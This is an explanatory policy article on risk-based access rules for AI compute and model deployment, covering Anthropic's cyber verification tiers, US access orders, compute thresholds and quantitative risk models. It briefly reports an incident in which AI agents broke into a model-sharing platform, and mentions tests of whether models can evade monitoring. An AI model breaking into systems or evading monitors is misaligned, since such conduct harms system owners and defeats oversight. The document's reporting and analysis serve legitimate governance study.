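# Risk thresholds as conditions for access to AI compute and for AI deployment

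## What a risk-based access rule does

A risk-based access rule, or *access gate*, withholds a resource or permission from anyone who fails a stated test of how much harm might result. In AI, the resource is usually advanced chips, data centre space, or one of the most capable models. Governments, chip sellers and AI companies all apply such rules.

A small firm that breaks into computer systems with their owners' consent, to find weaknesses before criminals do, might want help from Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The public versions of Claude block most of this work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, explains how the firm can apply for fewer blocks under a tier named Red Team Access. Unless it has an industry accreditation or similar proof in its own name, the firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about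 its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted test report, statement of work or client reference from the past twelve months. It must also attest to security controls such as background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks. If Anthropic approves the application, up to 75 people at the firm can use Claude with fewer blocks for work on the firm's own systems, while client work needs a separate approval. If Anthropic refuses, the firm keeps the public models and any lower tier it qualified for, and may apply again after seven days.

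The two outcomes differ greatly in practice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave one model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the tier below Red Team, four attempts succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked nothing and the model completed 34 attempts.

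### The five parts of a gate

The resource is what the rule controls access to, and the applicant is the person, organisation or object being tested. The *risk parameter* is the measured quantity that determines the decision, and the *eligibility threshold* is the value at which the decision changes. The consequence is what happens to applicants that pass and to those that fail.

Most of these are clear in the testing firm's case, but the risk parameter is harder. Anthropic wants to know the chance that the firm, or somebody who steals its passwords, will use the model for an attack. Nobody can measure that directly, so the company collects evidence about who the applicants are, whether they do this work for a living, and how well they guard their accounts. The threshold is a checklist, but Anthropic keeps some discretion, so an applicant who meets every item is still not guaranteed approval.

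In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed a very different access rule on the same family of models. It told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time. The rule's parameter was nationality, which is simple to state but only loosely related to how dangerous a user is. It was also hard to apply. When a provider cannot observe the parameter, the safe course is to refuse everyone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026), Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, which suggests that it had no quick way to sort them by nationality.

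Applicants can also face two checks in a row, first the company's and then the government's. *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos from Anthropic at the start of June, the first EU body to do so. ENISA had passed Anthropic's selection but then failed the US government's. Dragos and Cisco, two American firms on Anthropic's early list, kept a preview version after the US order (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*).

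### Compute, capability and risk

*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models, and the chips that supply it. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia and are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using large amounts of data until the model performs well. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests. A large training run needs thousands of closely linked chips for months. Answering a single request takes less compute, but inference continues for as long as people use the model. Deployment means making the model available to people outside the development team.

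A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is usually measured by the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten thousand times that of GPT-2.

Capability is what a model can do, and risk is the likelihood and severity of harm once people can use it. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, bases its terms on this difference. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions apply, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. A *risk threshold* is a limit stated directly as likelihood and severity, such as a yearly probability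 of a given number of deaths. Compute is a rough predictor of capability, so it is an even less direct measure of risk than capability is.

The 50 attempts with Opus 5.5 show why these terms should be kept separate. The model's ability stayed the same throughout, but how much of it a user could reach changed. The 34 completions amount to 68%, very close to the 67.6% that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists for Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark without safeguards. For this kind of task, then, Red Team Access gives users nearly all of the model's capability, and selecting those users and monitoring what they do keeps the risk down.

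### Who or what applies

Risk-based access rules differ in whom or what they test. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher writing about how control over chips could support regulation, outlines rules for countries, data centres, developers and models. Anthropic's programme includes a rule for customers.

| Applicant | Resource or permission | What the test examines | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
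| Country | Imports of advanced chips | Whether an international agency has certified its regulation of frontier AI | No imports |
| Data centre | Hosting very large training runs | Whether usage reports and inspections show only declared runs | A halt to the run, possibly sanctions |
| Developer | A large concentration of advanced chips | Whether the company submits to government oversight | No permission to build up the chips |
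| Model | Deployment | Results of independent safety tests | More tests, safeguards or training before release |
| Customer | Claude with fewer cyber blocks | Identity, type of work, security controls | Public models only |

The level at which a rule applies matters because a refusal affects everyone who depends on the applicant for access. Barring a country from importing chips affects its universities as well as its weapons laboratories, whereas testing each customer spares the harmless ones but requires a great many reviews. Belfield estimates that rules on frontier training need to cover only five to ten companies. By contrast, the plan OpenAI announced in April 2026 for its own cyber models covered thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

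### Reporting, refusal and rationing

None of the tests in the table contains a number. The best-known number in the field, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, comes from a reporting trigger in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. A developer who planned a training run above that figure had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests, but could still go ahead, whereas a developer who crosses the line in an eligibility test is refused.

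People confuse the two partly because one can develop into the other. In the path Belfield describes, companies start by notifying the government of large runs. Later the regulator asks for a risk assessment before each run, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant operators submit. Eventually a developer may not start a run until the regulator approves it. The threshold could stay at 10<sup>26</sup> throughout, even as developers above it went from having to notify the government to needing approval.

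Errors also have different consequences under the two rules. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a compute threshold catches large models with only harmless abilities and misses small dangerous ones, and concludes that it works best as a first filter. If the threshold only triggers reporting, the developer of a harmless model that crosses it has to do some paperwork and testing. If crossing it meant refusal, the developer would lose the model. A proxy can be good enough for reporting but unfit for refusal, so drafters have to decide which purpose a rule serves before arguing about where to set the threshold.

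Rationing begins after the eligibility test, when more applicants qualify than the supply can serve. The two are easily confused, as a dispute from April 2026 shows. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos and proposed adding roughly 70. The White House opposed this, according to the Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Officials cited security, which is an eligibility concern. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own use, which is a rationing concern. The refusal looked the same to the 70 organisations either way, but the security concern called for better safeguards and the capacity concern for more chips.

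### How scarce compute was in 2026

Data-centre space was extremely tight, with North American vacancy at 1% (Patrizio, *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%*, 2026). Tenants there took up 25 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (2026). Belfield equates five gigawatts with the demand of a city of a million people.

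CBRE, another property company, counts only the eight largest North American markets and reports similar results. Vacancy in those markets fell to 1.4% (Vincent, 2026). Builders had 7,481 megawatts under construction, nearly a quarter more than at the end of 2025, but tenants had already leased over 80% of it (CBRE, 2026). Less than 1,500 megawatts remained unleased, or about six months of demand according to CBRE's *State of the Market*.

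According to worldwide figures from the research firm DatacenterHawk, reported in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), 77 GW of rentable capacity had been built or leased in advance by the third quarter, compared with 51 GW for all of 2025, and vacancy had fallen from 3.5% to 1.8%. Another 9.4 GW under construction was still open to tenants, about half of the 18 GW that customers leased in the third quarter alone. That quarter's leasing was a record, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*. The three firms define their markets differently, so their totals can't be compared directly, but all of them find that heavy building has failed to loosen the market.

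The best public signal for chips is the rental price. A one-year contract for an H100, an older Nvidia chip that would be expected to get cheaper, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that short-notice rental capacity was sold out across every type of GPU. By mid-October an index of transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The gap is a reason not to read too much into any single price series. Prices rose faster for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January of 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200.

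The latest prices are less uniform. SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract prices for two of Nvidia's newer products, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX was trying to rent such chips, replied that prices were dropping for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising sharply for large, well-networked ones. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* records the exchange. Musk is a buyer describing one part of the market, and he gave no figures. But frontier training runs need large networked blocks, so an access rule for frontier training would apply to that part of the market.

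Sellers of compute already ration it by price and contract length, without any test of risk. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers, up from one year, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. The same article reports that Bank of America analysts expect demand to exceed supply until at least 2029.

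Conditions on access to compute would be effective largely because chips are scarce. Belfield's case for making access to chips conditional on oversight depends on this scarcity, because a company will accept inspections if that is the only way to get enough chips. The conditions do little if a refused applicant can rent the same compute from another provider. Belfield also concedes that the scheme loses much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers manage without huge concentrations of chips.

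### Scarcity by decision

Some shortages exist only because of restrictions on who may buy. In the autumn of 2026, a rack of B300 chips sold for about $600,000 on the international market and reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China, which US export controls bar from buying them. The restriction accounts for most of that gap. Nvidia has also told cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

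Access to models depends even more on the decision about who may use them, because a trained model is a file, and one customer's permission to use it does not use up another's. Serving each customer does take chips, though, so a developer may keep its list of users short either for safety or because it lacks computing power. The clearest example is Mythos in the spring of 2026. Anthropic cited safety. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, named after its programme for early users, said in June that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Some White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, speculated that the company was short of computing power. This was plausible, since OpenAI had scaled back its video generator Sora earlier in the year to free capacity for its main services, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute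 Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports.

Outsiders had little evidence for judging whether safety concerns or a chip shortage limited access. Developers do not publish how much spare capacity they have, and some of the evidence on a model's dangers is too sensitive to release. A company also has a reason to prefer the safety explanation, because it makes the product look more impressive than a chip shortage does. Access to Mythos Preview grew from about 50 organisations in April to roughly 200 by June, which is equally consistent with careful vetting and with waiting for hardware, and both could have been happening at once.

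Later releases gave better evidence of why Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with cyber and biology safeguards and keeps Mythos for vetted organisations. Since Anthropic can serve the model to the public as Fable, a shortage of chips is not the main reason it restricts Mythos. This comparison was not possible in April, when Mythos had no public version.

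Even then, a particular refusal or delay may have some other cause. According to Anthropic's help page, Red Team reviews are running past the two-week target because of high demand, so reviewers are scarce too. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for danger, did not get the model before its release, although similar American organisations did. A compute shortage seems an unlikely reason for leaving out one tester, and fear of misuse by a government safety institute seems even less likely. Critics suspected protectionism. A gatekeeper could clear up much of this by telling each refused applicant whether it failed the test or passed but was turned away for lack of capacity.

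## Choosing what to measure

A good risk parameter has four properties. The gatekeeper can know its value before the decision, outsiders can check it, applicants cannot easily manipulate it, and it rises and falls with the harm the rule should prevent. Nobody has found an AI risk parameter with all four.

| Parameter | Known before the decision? | Can outsiders check it? | How an applicant could manipulate it | Link to harm |
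|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Partly, from chip counts and cloud records | Leave part of the training out of the count | Weak |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Only once the model exists | Yes, with access to the model | Train for the test, or test half-heartedly | Fairly close, for the abilities tested |
| Estimated risk | Roughly, after testing | The reasoning, but hardly the result | Choose favourable assumptions | Closest in principle |
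| Reach after release | Only as a forecast, unless the gate caps it | Mostly from the developer's own counts | Sell through resellers | Affects the scale of harm, not its kind |
| Applicant's security, ownership or size | Yes | Yes, from documents and inspections | Set up a shell company | Loose |

The timing of a decision limits what can be measured. A chip seller decides before the buyer has trained anything, so it has no test results and must judge the buyer or the power of the chip, which US export rules measure as total processing performance. A company vetting customers already knows what its model can do and needs to find out who the customers are. The choice of measures is widest for model release, because the finished model can be tested.

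### Tests, risk estimates, reach and applicants

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specified harmful task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a demanding version that simulates a large part of an attack. For biological weapons, testers might ask novices to carry out a core sequence of steps in simulation, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. This comes close to measuring harm because the results reflect the mistakes real people make.

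A high score on such a test is good evidence of danger, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety, since the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. Easier tests become less useful once a model answers nearly every question correctly, because they no longer show how much more it could do. Developers justify releases partly by putting an upper bound on a model's risk, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) warns that they are running out of tests that can provide one. The funder Open Philanthropy had said earlier, in a call for research proposals, that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that policymakers expect of them.

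A risk estimate combines the test result with estimates of how many people would attempt the harm and how bad success would be. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of carrying out some attack from 1% to 3%. If 50 groups try each year, the model adds one expected attack a year. If five try, it adds one a decade. This increase over a stated baseline is called the *marginal risk*. The testers measured the increase of two percentage points, but the number of groups is a guess, and an applicant that writes its own estimate chooses that guess. Changing it from five to 50 raises the marginal risk tenfold.

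Reach matters because a flaw in a model with a hundred million users does more damage than the same flaw in a laboratory prototype. But user numbers are known only after release, so the EU AI Act uses reach as a secondary criterion. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer count its users. For such models, the plan to publish is a better parameter, and the gatekeeper can know it in advance.

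Properties of the applicant are the easiest to verify. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill that US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in 2026, would apply its full licensing scheme only to developers with very large revenue and AI spending. A company's accounts can show whether it meets such a test. But revenue mostly shows who can afford to comply, and a start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a dangerous model. Security and ownership are more relevant to theft and misuse, but they do not show what the model can do either.

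### How to estimate training compute

An outsider usually estimates a run's total compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the rated speed of each, the length of the run, and the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve.

GPT-4 makes a convenient example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, and 95 days is about 8.2 million seconds. At full speed the run would come to:

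25,000 × (3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (8.2 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is an upper limit, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If they ran at a third of their rated speed, the total would be about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, close to Belfield's figure of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Assuming 90 days at a quarter of rated speed gives 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and assuming 100 days at half of rated speed gives 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An outsider could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. That is accurate enough to place GPT-4 between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, but not to show which side of either line a model close to it falls on.

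The developer can use a better method before training begins. The number of weights the model uses on each token (a word or part of a word) is multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six, because training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. A model that uses 30 billion weights on each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

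Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then improve it through further training, including *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good answers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends counting only pretraining. It argues that the research linking compute to performance covers only that phase, that later training usually adds about 1% to the total, and that other companies may retrain the same model many times. But the paper also cites estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which a count of pretraining alone would miss. Lawmakers chose a broader count. A recital of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, and California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement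 learning.

### The legal lines at 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and its infrastructure from attack, and report serious incidents. The provider may argue that its model poses no such risk even though it exceeds the threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

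California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a report on each such model when they release it, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a panel convened by the governor wants to shorten this deadline to 48 hours. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those that New York and Illinois have enacted on the same subjects.

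Both of these thresholds, like the one in Executive Order 14110, trigger duties rather than determine eligibility, so a rule that refuses applicants cannot simply reuse the numbers.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a measure on practical grounds. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, a pattern described by scaling laws. A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing trade secrets. Developers are also discouraged from cutting compute to stay under the threshold, because doing so will generally leave them with a weaker model. And since compute costs money, a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, and claim only that it works better than the alternatives as a first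 filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support a fixed threshold, which may soon be obsolete. Small models keep overtaking larger and older ones, and techniques applied after pretraining can add a lot of ability for little compute. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker misdescribed the laws, which use compute to trigger scrutiny and base most other decisions on better measures.

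That reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Both sides agree that the proxy is loose, so the kind of error it makes matters. Testing can clear harmless models that the filter catches. But dangerous models that the filter misses are never tested, so improving the second stage doesn't help with them.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group the governor convened, accepted compute as a useful trigger but advised against relying on it alone. SB 53 followed this advice only in part, using revenue to determine which developers have the heavier duties but compute alone to determine which models count as frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions California has to make.

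### What the 2026 evidence shows

The most important new evidence is a December disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used considerably less. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so an incomplete count does not explain the low totals.

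The disclosure looks more striking next to the expected trend. Heim and Koessler put growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in early 2023 would reach about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> by early 2026. Days before Anthropic's disclosure, David Sacks associated leading models with roughly 10<sup>27</sup>, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Most of Anthropic's models used less than a tenth of that. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the fourfold rate describes the largest runs and some Claude models are small by design. But some of the models that advanced the frontier were also below the line.

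Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. If so, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a developer, but the law's duty to report on each frontier model doesn't apply to Anthropic's models below that threshold. Nesov also guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and that newer methods could now produce an equally capable model with a third of that. He bases these guesses on hardware and prices. If they are roughly right, a developer could now match Fable 5, which the US government restricted in June, with only about as much compute as California's threshold.

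Anthropic no longer supports the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold alone could miss some highly capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He added that, because the rules relied on the threshold, they did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for models from large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most rivals because it believes it trains models more efficiently, although it cannot see their figures.

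Sacks objects that a 10<sup>25</sup> line would burden smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an advantage. Anthropic's version largely avoids this by applying only to large developers. A better reason for caution is that GPT-4 crossed 10<sup>25</sup> more than three years ago, so the lower line covers many models well behind the frontier. That seems tolerable if crossing the line only triggers reports and tests, but it would be very hard to defend as grounds for refusing a release.

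One possible replacement for compute is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November. An employee of the evaluator METR, writing in a personal capacity, called it much better than compute alone because it reflects better training methods as well as more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes that comment and adds that different developers' losses are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently and use different data.

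Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while leaving the loss unchanged. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
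| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The figures also undermine Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and a pretraining count would probably have missed most of that gain. The EU and California count more than pretraining, which is the better approach, although even a full count can fall below the threshold, as it has with Anthropic's models.

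### Small models and ordinary crime

In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) examines low-compute models, defined as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, or weights. In data on more than 5,000 openly available models, the model size needed to average 35% across six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year.

The study then estimates the computing power needed to run campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, modelled on real cases. Many of the estimates fit within the capacity of a single V100, an old Nvidia data-centre chip, or an Apple M2 Ultra. Ten V100s, available on eBay for thousands of dollars, would cover even the upper estimates. Puri also measured ordinary workloads such as protein structure prediction and the transcription of customer calls. Each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough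 to prevent those campaigns would also block the ordinary workloads.

This evidence concerns the cost of running models and does not bear directly on training compute. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully. Still, the 30-billion-weight example above, at 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, falls below both legal thresholds, and a model of that size would need more than 55 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU's.

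Heim and Koessler could answer that their filter is for large-scale societal harm, and that other laws should deal with what small models can do. That answer is reasonable for fraud and deepfakes, but weaker if the same compression also gives small models more dangerous abilities, which the study did not test. The evidence from 2026 supports Hooker's view that a fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated, but it is a much weaker argument against using compute to decide which models to examine first.

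### Filtering by compute, deciding by test

A two-stage design uses a compute threshold to select models for testing and the test results to determine which safeguards they need. A developer notifies the regulator when a planned training run will exceed the threshold, tests the finished model for dangerous capabilities, and then applies the necessary safeguards. Heim and Koessler would let a regulator impose precautionary safeguards as soon as a model exceeds the threshold, provided the developer can remove them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

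The share of dangerous models that the gate catches is the share that the filter selects times the share of those that the tests detect. If the filter selects six of ten dangerous models and the tests detect 90% of the models they examine, the gate catches 54% on average. Perfect tests would raise this only to 60%, whereas a looser filter that selects nine of the ten would raise it to 81% with the same tests. The looser filter would also send more harmless models for testing, so the supply of competent testers limits how low the filter's threshold can be.

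Lowering the compute threshold cannot catch every efficiently trained model, so the first stage needs other ways to identify models. One is the Commission's power to designate models below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations, to catch the most capable models, or with user numbers, to catch the most widely used. A regulator could also require a short, cheap benchmark for models below the threshold, and full testing for any that score highly.

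Some dangers may not show up in any single training run. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, so a developer can speed up its progress without training anything unusually large. California's panel recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Kaplan proposes combining capability benchmarks taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the company. Kaplan also proposes that developers wait before using a new model to build the next one.

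A two-stage rule also needs a default for inconclusive test results, which will be common if tests can no longer put an upper bound on what a model can do. Without one, the developer will argue that no test found a danger, the regulator will argue that no test ruled one out, and the outcome will depend on who holds out longer. The default can be to keep Heim and Koessler's precautionary safeguards in place until the tests clear the model. An inconclusive result then leaves the public protected and gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests.

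## Setting the threshold

Setting an eligibility threshold requires a value judgement about how much harm is acceptable and an estimate of how the measured quantity relates to that harm. If a regulator publishes only a test score or a compute figure, critics can see neither, so they can't tell whether they disagree with the judgement or the estimate.

### From tolerable harm to a test score

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes starting with the harm and working back to the test. The first step is to state the tolerable risk as a likelihood and a severity. For example, a regulator might say that a model must not raise the yearly chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The second step is to model the path from what the AI can do to the harm: who would attempt it, how often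 they would succeed, and how much damage would follow. The third is to run that model backwards to find the capability level at which the risk reaches the limit.

In the earlier example, 50 groups each try one attack a year with a 1% chance of success. If the regulator tolerates one additional successful attack per decade, or 0.1 a year, the model can raise each group's chance of success by up to 0.2 percentage points, from 1% to 1.2%. The regulator then needs to know which test result corresponds to that increase. Experts might judge that a model able to solve the medium tasks in a hacking test would add 0.1 percentage points, and one able to solve the hard tasks 0.5. The threshold then lies between the two, and a cautious regulator would set it just above the medium tasks, which also leaves some room for measurement error.

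If only five groups would try, the same tolerance allows an increase of two percentage points, and a model that solves the hard tasks passes easily. People who seem to disagree about acceptable risk may therefore actually disagree about how many attackers there are.

Koessler and her co-authors think risk estimates are too unreliable to decide cases directly yet. They would base everyday decisions on a capability threshold and use a risk threshold to justify where they set it. If risk estimates improve, they would give them a more direct role. They consider regulators the most legitimate body to choose the tolerable level of risk.

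Most developers have skipped the first step, which is to state how much risk is tolerable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that they prefer capability thresholds because they have little data on past failures and may face new kinds of failure. Aviation regulators, by comparison, can set a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have such data and understand how aircraft fail. The lack of data is a good reason not to decide individual cases on a risk estimate, but a weaker reason to leave the tolerable level unstated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of capability thresholds in place of risk criteria among the field's unsolved problems. Without a stated tolerance, a developer can show that it added safeguards when a model crossed a capability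 threshold, but nobody can judge whether those safeguards were enough.

A risk tolerance has to specify the period, the deployment conditions and the attacker it assumes. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, defines risk as expected harm over a stated period, calculated by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the harm it would do and adding up the results. The same model can carry different risks under different deployment conditions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that companies often don't say whether they are assessing what a novice or an expert could do with the model, and a test that assumes novices may miss most of the danger.

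Another weakness of expected harm is that it treats one certain death and a one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as equally bad. A regulator that is more worried about disasters must either add a limit on the probability that harm exceeds some level or give large accidents extra weight.

### What risk models can estimate

The most detailed attempt so far covers cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success, and the damage per success.

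The researchers first estimated these factors for a world with little or no AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. They then sampled repeatedly from the resulting ranges to get a distribution of losses. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

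In seven of the nine scenarios, AI from October 2025 raised the expected loss, and AI that could solve every benchmark task raised it further. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios. A threshold based only on how often AI-assisted attacks succeed would therefore miss part of the harm, since AI may also attract more attackers or let them hit richer targets.

The risk estimates are very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies its factors, so three factors that are each 70% too low make the total 37 times too low.

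The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking it into account. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. The distribution of total risk was also so skewed that its average lay above the middle half of the estimates. A limit on average harm would therefore depend heavily on the most pessimistic estimates, which would have little effect on a limit on the median.

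In two scenarios, AI appeared to make attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated experts who thought that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the narrower ranges these experts gave, which lowered the average. The way the estimators expressed uncertainty therefore helped to reverse the estimated effect of AI. The models also leave out improvements in defence, which pushes their risk estimates up, and entirely new kinds of attack, which pushes them down.

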